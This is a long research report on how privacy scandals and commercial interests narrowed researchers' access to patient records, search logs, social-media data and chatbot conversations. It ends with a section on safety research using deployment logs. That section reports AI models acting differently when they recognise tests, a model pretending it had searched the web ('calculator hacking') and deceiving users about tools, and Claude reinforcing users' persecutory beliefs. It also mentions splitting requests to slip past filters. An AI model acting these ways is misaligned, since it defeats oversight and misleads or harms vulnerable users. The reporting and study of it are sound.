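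Cosmos offers the clearest comparison with England. In 2025 researchers from Epic and Microsoft described a family of models they had trained on the Cosmos records of more than 100 million patients. Like Foresight, the models predict the next event in a medical history, but Epic's team could publish its results, while Foresight's remained inside NHS England's system. The hospitals that supplied Epic's data had chosen to join the pool, and nobody had promised to use the records only for Covid-19.

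Commercial interest probably explains these pools better than the scandals do. Sloan Kettering gave one company exclusive rights in exchange for shares that turned out to be worth little. A hospital that joins a pool can supply the same records to many customers and keep a copy for its own use.

States have added some conditions. A 2020 California law requires contracts to sell or license de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification, and requires businesses that sell such data to say so in their privacy policies. The legislature passed it mainly to settle how the state's new consumer privacy act applied to medical data, and it exempted properly de-identified patient data from most of that act. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent for many uses of health information that HIPAA does not cover, such as data from apps. It exempts records that HIPAA protects and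 data that hospitals have de-identified under HIPAA's rules. Neither law would have prevented Sloan Kettering from sharing its slides with Paige.

### Why the English scandals had more effect

American patients who read about Project Nightingale had no national opt-out. HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital to restrict how it shares their records, but the hospital can usually refuse, and patients have no say once it has de-identified the data. Angry patients therefore could not reduce the number of people in an American dataset by opting out, as 1.3 million people did in England in June 2021.

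The lack of an opt-out in the United States explains only part of the difference, because England's does not cover de-identified data either. The English opt-outs had most effect as a protest, because they showed ministers, who could stop the GP data plan, how unpopular it was. In the United States, senators could write letters about Ascension, but its managers decided what to do with the records. Ascension was Google's paying customer and wanted the tools, so it had little reason to end the project unless it lost patients or broke the law.

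Who controls the records seems to matter more than which country they are in. The Royal Free controlled its own patients' records and made its own contract with DeepMind. After the scandal, it rewrote the contract and kept using the app, much as an American hospital might have done, even though the regulator had ruled against the trust. The English disputes that cut off data concerned national collections, which a single decision could stop. The GPs who supplied the records also had national bodies to represent them.

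American datasets therefore avoid the selection bias that opt-outs cause, but they have another kind, because they include only patients of hospitals that made a deal. Jim Breyer, one of Paige's investors, said in 2018 that its software could offer second opinions around the country, because "not everyone of course has access to a Sloan Kettering." The hospital's slides came from patients who did have access, and their cancers may have been rarer or more advanced than those a small-town pathologist sees. Paige later used slides from other institutions, which should have reduced that problem.

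## AOL search logs and Facebook data

AOL and Facebook each controlled the records of what their users did online, so either company could open or close access on its own. In 2006 AOL, then a large American internet provider, published about 20 million of its users' searches for researchers to use and withdrew them within days. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, Facebook cut back the data that outside programs could collect, though it had already closed the access route that led to the scandal. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 without any privacy scandal. EU law now entitles some researchers to data from the largest platforms, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no requests for non-public data.

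### How a list of searches identified a woman in Georgia

Around the end of July 2006, AOL posted online the searches that about 650,000 of its members had made between March and May. It had pseudonymised the data by replacing each user name with a random number, as Time magazine later described. The file contained an average of about 31 searches per member, with each member's searches listed under the same number.

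*NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (Battelle, 2006) quotes the *New York Times* account of how its reporters identified AOL user 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in a specific subdivision in Lilburn's county. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers.

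None of those searches identifies anyone on its own. Thousands of people might want a landscaper in Lilburn. But suppose 600 people live in the subdivision and one American in 1,000 has the surname Arnold. A neighbourhood of that size would usually have at most one Arnold, and a telephone directory would give the address. People often search for their own names and the places where they live, so many search histories contain similar clues.

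The number also connects the identifying searches to the private ones. Ruth Calder, the invented head teacher, might look up her school's term dates in March, her own name in April and recovery from acromegaly surgery in May. If AOL had released each search without a number, the surgery search could have come from anybody. Schneier made this point in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, noting that a person's search for their own name, combined with their query about buying ecstasy, becomes evidence of a crime.

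A search history might be false evidence about the user. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger reading her history could have thought she had them. World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* describes a user number linked to searches for both jobs at particular companies and drug treatment. An employer who identified the user might have assumed that the job seeker needed drug treatment, although someone else could have been using the account.

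### What AOL did, and what search companies published later

Bloggers found the file on the first weekend of August, and AOL took it down by Sunday night, but other people had already posted copies. AOL called the release "an innocent enough attempt to reach out to the academic community" that nobody had properly vetted, according to MediaPost's *AOL Search Data Released* (2006). Two weeks later the chief technology officer left and AOL fired two other workers. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reported that some of the searches contained Social Security numbers. The World Privacy Forum, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing in its *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) that AOL had broken its own privacy policy.

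The scandal caused the withdrawal, but researchers could still get copies of the data. Some academics kept using them, while others thought it wrong to study people who had never agreed to it.

The large American search companies do not seem to have published another log since that shows the words people typed and keeps each person's searches together. Some search companies have released data with only one of these features. The Russian company Yandex published search histories for a programming contest but replaced the words with numbers. Microsoft's ORCAS collection pairs searches with the pages people clicked on, but has no user codes and leaves out searches that few people had made.

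These releases are safer, but each rules out some research. Developers can use Yandex's numbers to train a model to rank results from a user's past clicks, but not to study how patients word their questions. Microsoft's pairs omit rare searches and don't show how one person moves from a vague question to a precise one. The AOL affair is the most likely reason for the caution, though the companies also had a commercial reason to keep search logs private, since the logs are valuable to competitors.

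### What Facebook closed after Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The app collected data about the people who took the quiz and about their friends, who had not agreed to it. Facebook's rules let apps do this at the time. The rules did not let Kogan pass the data on, but he gave data on tens of millions of people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The press reported this in March 2018, and it became a worldwide story because the consultancy had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

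Facebook responded within weeks by restricting its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software request data automatically. Apps now needed Facebook's approval to read posts and comments from public pages, and the company also restricted access to groups and events. The scandal almost certainly caused these changes, since Facebook gave it as the reason.

However, the change did not match what people had objected to. They were angry that an app could collect data about its users' friends, which Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would end. In 2018, academics mostly lost the ability to download material that anyone with a browser could still read, such as comments under a newspaper's or a politician's posts. Netvizz, a free tool many of them used for this, lost its access. A student could still copy comments by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands needed for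 a study such as comparing how supporters of two parties talk about immigration.

Facebook had reason to distrust people who said they were doing research, since Kogan was a university researcher and had described his app as academic. Public comments also carry names, and someone who collected millions of them could build a file of people's political opinions. But the restrictions did not limit Facebook's own use of the same comments. They also applied to academics who had broken no rule and now needed the company's permission to study it.

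### Social Science One

Facebook offered a replacement that spring, a partnership called Social Science One. Academics led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford would choose the research projects, and Facebook would supply the data. The main dataset did not reach researchers until 2020. It listed web links shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users in each age group, sex and country had viewed, clicked or shared them.

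To protect individuals, Facebook added random noise to the counts, following a method called differential privacy. Suppose 40 women in their thirties shared a link, and the computer adds a random number, usually between −20 and 20. The published count might be 27 or 55. Nobody can tell from it whether a particular woman shared the link, because the count could easily have been the same without her.

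Noise has little effect on large totals. In this example, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher adds up 10,000 such counts, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is 10 × √10,000, or 1,000. That is 0.25% of the total, which is about 400,000.

The noise does more harm when a researcher uses the counts to explain something else, such as whether links that more women share stay popular for longer. In the simplest case, the measured relationship is the true one multiplied by V ÷ (V + N), where V is the variance of the true counts and N is the variance of the noise. If the true counts and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10, both variances are 100 and the relationship looks half as strong as it is. Because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, researchers could correct for this, although they needed more data to reach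 the same certainty.

The American figures left out users whose political leaning Facebook could not infer, about half of its users in the country. Researchers using the data could not correct for the error because they did not know about it. It came to light in 2021, after an Italian researcher noticed that the dataset did not agree with a report Facebook had published. Facebook apologised.

Omitting people with no detectable political leaning introduced selection bias, because they probably read less about politics. Anyone using the figures would probably have overestimated how much Americans share political news. The academics had no way to count the missing users, whereas NHS England publishes how many patients have opted out of research.

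### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

Many researchers and journalists had meanwhile moved to CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that showed how many reactions, comments and shares each post from a public page received. It was quick enough to follow a false story during an election. It did not include the text of comments, so it replaced only part of the data academics had lost in 2018. Journalists used it to show that right-wing commentators often had the most popular posts on Facebook. The company disputed this, arguing that reactions are a poor measure of how many people see a post.

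Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. No privacy scandal preceded the closure, and the tool covered only public posts. Meta said its newer Content Library was better, and it is in one respect, because it shows how often people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan and analyse the posts inside a controlled system. Commercial newsrooms, which had relied on CrowdTangle, do not qualify.

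The Content Library therefore resembles the NHS's secure data environments, which NHS England uses to protect patients whose records it holds on their behalf. One large difference is that Meta decides what the library contains and is also the subject of much of the research done in it.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into Meta in April 2024, partly over the lack of an independent tool for monitoring elections in real time, a purpose for which researchers had used CrowdTangle. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that this part of the inquiry was still open on 30 November 2026. Meta's promises on other parts became binding that day, but they do not help researchers. They cover how users report illegal content and appeal against Meta's decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts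 Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

### Twitter's closure without a privacy scandal

Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Elon Musk had bought the company a few months earlier and needed revenue. Twitter began charging for data, up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for large quantities. Musk also complained that AI companies were training models on Twitter posts without paying.

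Commercial interest, not privacy, explains this decision. Most tweets stayed public, and paying customers could still get them in bulk. But academics ended up in much the same position as after Facebook's restrictions in 2018, or a worse one, since Facebook had at least offered a substitute.

Researchers at the University of Washington tried to measure the loss by counting published studies that used Twitter data. The number fell in 2023, after rising every year since 2006. The count may understate the damage, because much of the work published that year used tweets collected before the change. But some of the fall could have other causes, such as waning interest in pandemic studies.

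The effect of Facebook's 2018 restrictions is harder to measure by counting papers. An academic who could no longer collect comments might have used CrowdTangle to write a paper about reactions instead. The number of papers would stay the same, even though nobody had answered the original question.

### What EU law gives researchers in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, legally requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper, calls this a significant shift from earlier arrangements, which no law regulated. The duty applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services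 Act*).

Article 40 of the Act separates public from non-public data. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can see, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. For non-public data, which might include records of how a platform ranks posts or flags them as harmful, a national regulator must first vet the researcher and the project. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a term that covers illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children.

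In July 2025, the European Commission set out the further rules that the vetted route needed in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Researchers have been able to use the route since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data. The regulators had approved none by 16 September and seem to have approved none since.

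*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, explained the delay. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, meet formal security standards and write a data protection impact assessment. They must also show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, and apply separately for each platform. Regulators send questions back over several rounds, and the Irish regulator decides most cases because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues platforms must publish by law are still superficial.

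Some of this caution is reasonable, since the data may include private behaviour as revealing as Arnold's searches, and Kogan's university post did not stop him from passing data on. During the drafting of the rules, platforms argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive material. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell such data. Her reply weakens the platforms' claim to be protecting their users, though it does not show that researchers would be careful.

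Researchers' access to public data has come closer to a practical result through the case against X. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, partly over researchers' access, and in December 2025 it found X in breach and fined it. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X then agreed to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from scraping (collecting posts from the website with software). In June the board of national regulators judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it in July with some clarifications and gave X six months to make the changes, until about January 2027.

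If X complies, European law will have restored some of the data access that Twitter withdrew in 2023, but for fewer people and purposes. A linguist studying slang would qualify only if the project concerned a systemic risk. Researchers outside the EU can apply, so a British team could use the Act to study risks in the EU, but not to find out whether a platform's new limits on teenagers' late-night use work in Britain. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded British taskforce on data access, wants better access in Britain to answer questions like this.

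In August 2026 the Commission extended the regime to Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the chatbot can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services.

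## Chatbot conversations and the privacy disputes over them

People tell chatbots things they would not have typed into AOL's search box, and the companies keep much of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train models on at least some consumers' conversations. Disputes since 2023 have mostly led to new settings and warnings, such as an option to refuse training. In 2026, Anthropic gave up some of the data it held, but it did so for its business customers, not the public. No dispute seems to have reduced the number of conversations the companies publish, since they published hardly any to begin with.

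### What the companies keep

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats | How long it normally keeps them | What it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats it has de-identified for training, or needs for safety or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Five years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | Feedback on answers, for five years |
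| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
| Meta | Yes | No period stated | |

The first row combines OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, with its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The other rows come from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's account of its training data. In 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), Meta let people opt out of training only in Brazil and Europe, though it promised not to train on chats users had deleted.

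Deleting a chat does not always remove every copy. If a ChatGPT user allows training, OpenAI may already have de-identified the conversation and disconnected it from the account, and its 30-day deletion does not cover that copy. Google may also keep chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Suppose a head teacher with acromegaly asks Google's Gemini how soon after her operation she can go back to running her school, and a reviewer reads the chat before she deletes it. The copy Google keeps will not be linked to her account, but the text will still describe a head teacher with a rare disease.

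Opting out has limits too. At OpenAI, it affects only new conversations. Google can still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services after a user opts out. Both companies offer temporary chats that they do not train on. Google keeps these for 72 hours and OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, and Anthropic left its commercial services out of its 2025 change to the training rules. OpenAI normally deletes what business customers send and receive through its API after 30 days, and it never logs prompts or answers for customers with a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic tells its commercial customers that if its automated checks flag a chat for breaking its rules, it can keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

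The chatbot logs that companies train on come mostly from personal accounts. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a drug dose at home, the question may end up in the training data, but the same question typed into a hospital's system usually will not.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. The Hill's *OpenAI* reports that the fault also exposed some users' messages and payment information. At the end of the month, the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

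Garante's order addressed the leak and also questioned OpenAI's right to train on personal data at all. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its use of data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training. OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April. Europeans got a form for objecting to the use of their data for training, and new users had to confirm their age. Users could also switch off the use of their conversations for training, as DW reported.

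The block very likely caused OpenAI to add the form and the age check, since both met Garante's demands within weeks. It is less clear whether the block also led to the training switch, which OpenAI released worldwide a few days before the service returned to Italy. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had been working on the switch for months and that it did not come from the ban. She had an obvious reason to say so, but Garante had no power to demand a worldwide setting, though the block may have hastened its release.

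The switch that let users refuse training had little to do with the leak, since a fault that shows one user's chat titles to another can affect people whether or not they have refused training. At first the switch also turned off saved history, so people who refused training lost their past conversations. OpenAI later separated the two settings.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, ruling only on jurisdiction, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Like the lawsuits over the Royal Free's and Chicago's records, the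 case ended without a decision on whether the use of the data had been lawful.

### Shared chats in public view

In 2025, conversations from three chatbots appeared in places their users had not expected. In each case, people had pressed a button to share a chat, and there had been no security breach. Many of them seem to have thought they were saving the chat or sending it to one person.

Meta had launched an app for its chatbot that April, with a public feed called Discover where users could post conversations. By June journalists were finding medical and legal questions there, some with names or home addresses. Meta then added a warning that users saw before posting to the feed.

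ChatGPT let users create a web link to a conversation and tick a box to make the page discoverable by search engines. At the end of July, reporters found about 4,500 of these pages through Google, including accounts of addiction and abuse. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately, called it a short-lived experiment, and began removing the pages from search results. By then a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 shared conversations. As with AOL's search logs, taking down the originals did not delete the copies.

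In August, reporters found in search results more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button created a public page without warning users that search engines could list it. xAI does not seem to have announced a change comparable to OpenAI's.

These controls match the objection much better than Italy's did. OpenAI withdrew the feature within about a day of the complaints, which were almost certainly the cause. But the change only affected what strangers could find, not what OpenAI kept or trained on. People who wanted to study chats could no longer search for the shared ones, which users had never offered for study.

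### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduces those articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans or to customers with zero data retention. Someone who deleted a chat in June would normally have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI now had to keep it in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI was still holding some of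 the data from April to September.

OpenAI said in October that it would not hand over that data "at this time". In November the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs a different set, a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The publishers had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and supply only the relevant chats, but the judge required the whole sample, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

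OpenAI objected that nearly all of these people had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Nobody had asked them, and they could not opt out. De-identification was also a weak protection, as Li's test on Anthropic's interviews showed. But a search for known phrases would have missed answers that paraphrased an article, and it would have let OpenAI choose the evidence against itself. The court also restricted who could see the logs. That makes the risk much smaller than in AOL's release, though the people in the sample have to rely on lawyers and their experts to follow the restrictions.

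Neither order gave users new controls, but OpenAI promised in November to develop encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading people's chats. The dispute is unusual because it increased outsiders' access to chatbot logs, though only for the parties to one lawsuit, and academics could not apply to see the sample.

### Companies that began using more

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it would train on users' chats unless they turned this off. Previously, it had trained on them only if users had turned this on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For users who allowed training, Anthropic extended the retention period from 30 days to five years. Anthropic said the data would improve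 its models and its systems for detecting scams and abuse.

The default setting matters because most people leave it alone. If one user in ten changes it, a company that uses chats only when people opt in gets chats from 10% of users, while one that uses them unless people opt out gets chats from 90%.

Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. Critics pointed to the pop-up window, which had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch already set to allow training. The German technology site heise online noted in *Opt-out required* that Anthropic had until then set itself apart from competitors by not using chats for training. The criticism does not seem to have changed the policy, which was in force by late 2025. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many people refused, a figure that would show what users thought.

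On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. Meta excluded some subjects from advertising, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Users could not opt out, according to Fortune (2025), though the policy did not at first apply in the UK, the EU or South Korea. Leaving out these places suggests that Meta expected trouble from their regulators, but Fortune does not give a reason.

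OpenAI now shows adverts to people on its cheaper plans and can use their past chats to choose them. In Europe it needs their consent first. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, dated May 2026, this depends on the user's settings. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and would announce any change clearly.

Five months after it started using chats for adverts, Meta introduced Incognito Chats. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, it does not save these chats and processes them in a secure environment that its own staff cannot see into. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, warned that if the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, there may be no record of it to examine, according to Digital Watch's *WhatsApp introduces private AI chat mode for Meta AI conversations*. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline describes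 this as a possible lack of accountability for WhatsApp, the Meta-owned app that offers the mode.

### The business customers of 2026

The main dispute of 2026 was about data retention and did not start with a leak. On 9 June, Anthropic released two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use them, business customers had to let Anthropic store their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, even if they had zero-retention agreements for its other models. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats.

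Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone who wants forbidden instructions might send 300 slightly different versions of a question in the hope that one gets through. A log makes it possible to recognize these as a single attempt, which a system would miss if it checked each request separately and kept no record. Anthropic said its staff could read the stored data only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and that it would log every instance of access.

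Banks, hospitals and law firms found Anthropic's data retention requirement hard to accept because of their confidentiality duties. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the affected models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). On 19 August OpenAI took advantage, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios compared the two companies' policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

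Anthropic changed course about two weeks later, when it launched Fable 5.1. Its new arrangement lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that scan a rolling window of that data for signs of misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero retention. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's list of the models subject to the rule.

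Anthropic's change is the strongest evidence that a dispute over chatbot data made a company hold less of it. The company gave its customers' difficulties as the reason, and within three months it changed what they had objected to. Commercial interest is consistent with that explanation, because the customers who objected were paying. OpenAI's offer gave them an alternative, which users of free chatbots also have, though they seldom switch together.

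Greater privacy for customers weakens oversight. OpenAI's staff will learn only the type and severity of a suspected misuse, unless the customer chooses to share more. Under Anthropic's system, the customer's own employees review the warnings. That works well when a thief has stolen the customer's password, but it is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what would happen in that case.

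### The conversations researchers can download

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on conversations that universities and non-profit groups have collected. The two best-known collections come from websites that offered free chatbots.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2023 | 2024 |
| Conversations | One million, with 25 models | One million, with OpenAI's models |
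| Collected | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Internet addresses they came from | About 210,000 | About 205,000 |
| How users agreed | By accepting the website's terms | By explicitly consenting before they could chat |

A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from a demonstration of their own model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots. The group told visitors in the terms of use that their conversations might be released. It replaced names with placeholders but kept and labeled offensive and dangerous requests so that other researchers could study them.

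To build the WildChat dataset, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and its university partners paid for access to OpenAI's models and let people use them for free if they agreed to share their chats. This stated condition made consent clearer. The team used software to remove personal details and scrambled users' internet addresses, but kept each user's country or state. The openly available version leaves out conversations that automated tools rated as toxic.

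A user's consent does not cover the people they write about. Someone who pastes in an email for translation may include a colleague's name and illness. In 2024, researchers found personal details in 48% of the WildChat translation requests they examined. They also found that software for spotting names and numbers misses sensitive subjects such as drug use, which can be revealing even without a name.

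Both collections have selection bias. Their users chose a site popular with programmers and AI enthusiasts, and knew that researchers might publish what they wrote. Many of WildChat's users were in Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and many of its requests were for help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The collections have little from people who talk to one chatbot every day for months, and almost nothing from businesses. Ruth might ask ChatGPT about her surgery from her own account, but probably not on a site that had just told her it would publish the conversation.

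In August 2025 the WildChat team released about 3.2 million conversations, dating up to that July. Chatbot Arena's operators have also published more of theirs. ShareChat, from late 2025, contains more than 140,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, which its makers collected from links that users had made public. ShareChat widens the range of chatbots covered, but publishing a chat is not the same as agreeing to its use in research. After that summer's exposures, it is fair to doubt that all of these users knew their chats were public.

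The ChatGPT and Grok exposures did not stop the larger WildChat, which came out within weeks of them. Anthropic did not withdraw its interviews when Li asked. Before 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not been publishing their users' ordinary conversations and mostly released statistics about them, so there was little to withdraw after a scandal. The AOL affair may partly explain why they did not publish the conversations. A company could have planned a release and dropped it after the 2025 headlines, but only its internal records would show that, and none seem to have become public.

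## What safety research needs from deployment data

Safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. They often begin with laboratory tests, writing prompts likely to cause trouble and grading a model's answers. Records of real conversations can show how often the trouble occurs outside the laboratory, whom it affects, and problems nobody thought to test for. Chatbot companies publish few of these records, so most of the large studies come from their own staff.

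### What laboratory tests miss

Models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work at OpenAI and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model classed at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of test as tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

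Good results on safety tests are hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of conversations in ordinary use.

Testers without a chatbot of their own also need real examples for comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body, used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Real tasks let its researchers tell whether a model suspects a test because of the task itself or because of the artificial computer system around it. The institute did not need any company's logs for this, but its staff are not typical users.

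Real misuse is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Anthropic has reported attempted fraud and cyberattacks, some by people using login details stolen from business customers. Each request in such an attempt may look like ordinary work on its own.

### Effects on vulnerable users

In December 2025 researchers from Anthropic and two outside institutions analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They were looking for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs or take over judgments and decisions that should reflect the person's own values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

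About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorted belief. In some of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have a nearly even chance of containing no severe case of distorted belief.

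The problems were also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on those ratings alone could make the problem worse.

These rates are uncertain. The larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counted as agreeing with a "severe" one. Sharma and colleagues could also study only one conversation at a time. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and the true share is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice do not always return to tell the chatbot.

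Logs alone cannot show that a chatbot harmed anyone, since people who are already unhappy may use it more. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) therefore combined an analysis of real conversations with a 28-day randomised trial. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, but a small group of heavy users often had emotional conversations. In the trial, the researchers assigned people different models and instructions for using them. Voice models were associated with better well-being after the researchers controlled for time spent, while longer use was associated with worse well-being. People chose how long to chat, so the trial cannot show whether long use made them feel worse or feeling worse made them chat longer.

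### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

OpenAI has also used old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented head teacher with acromegaly, asked ChatGPT last month whether she could stop the steroid tablets she has taken since her operation. Williams and colleagues would keep the conversation up to her question, have the unreleased model write a new reply, and have another model grade it. By repeating this over many conversations, OpenAI can forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with real use after the release.

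The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

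The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, they were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Developers don't know in advance which categories will change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix.

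The method depends on users' privacy choices. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed it to train on their chats, and it left out temporary chats and business customers. People who opt out of training are therefore also left out of this safety test. Williams and colleagues say privacy changes are one of the things that could make old conversations a poorer guide to future use. A company could ask about training and safety testing separately, and some people who refuse the first might accept the second.

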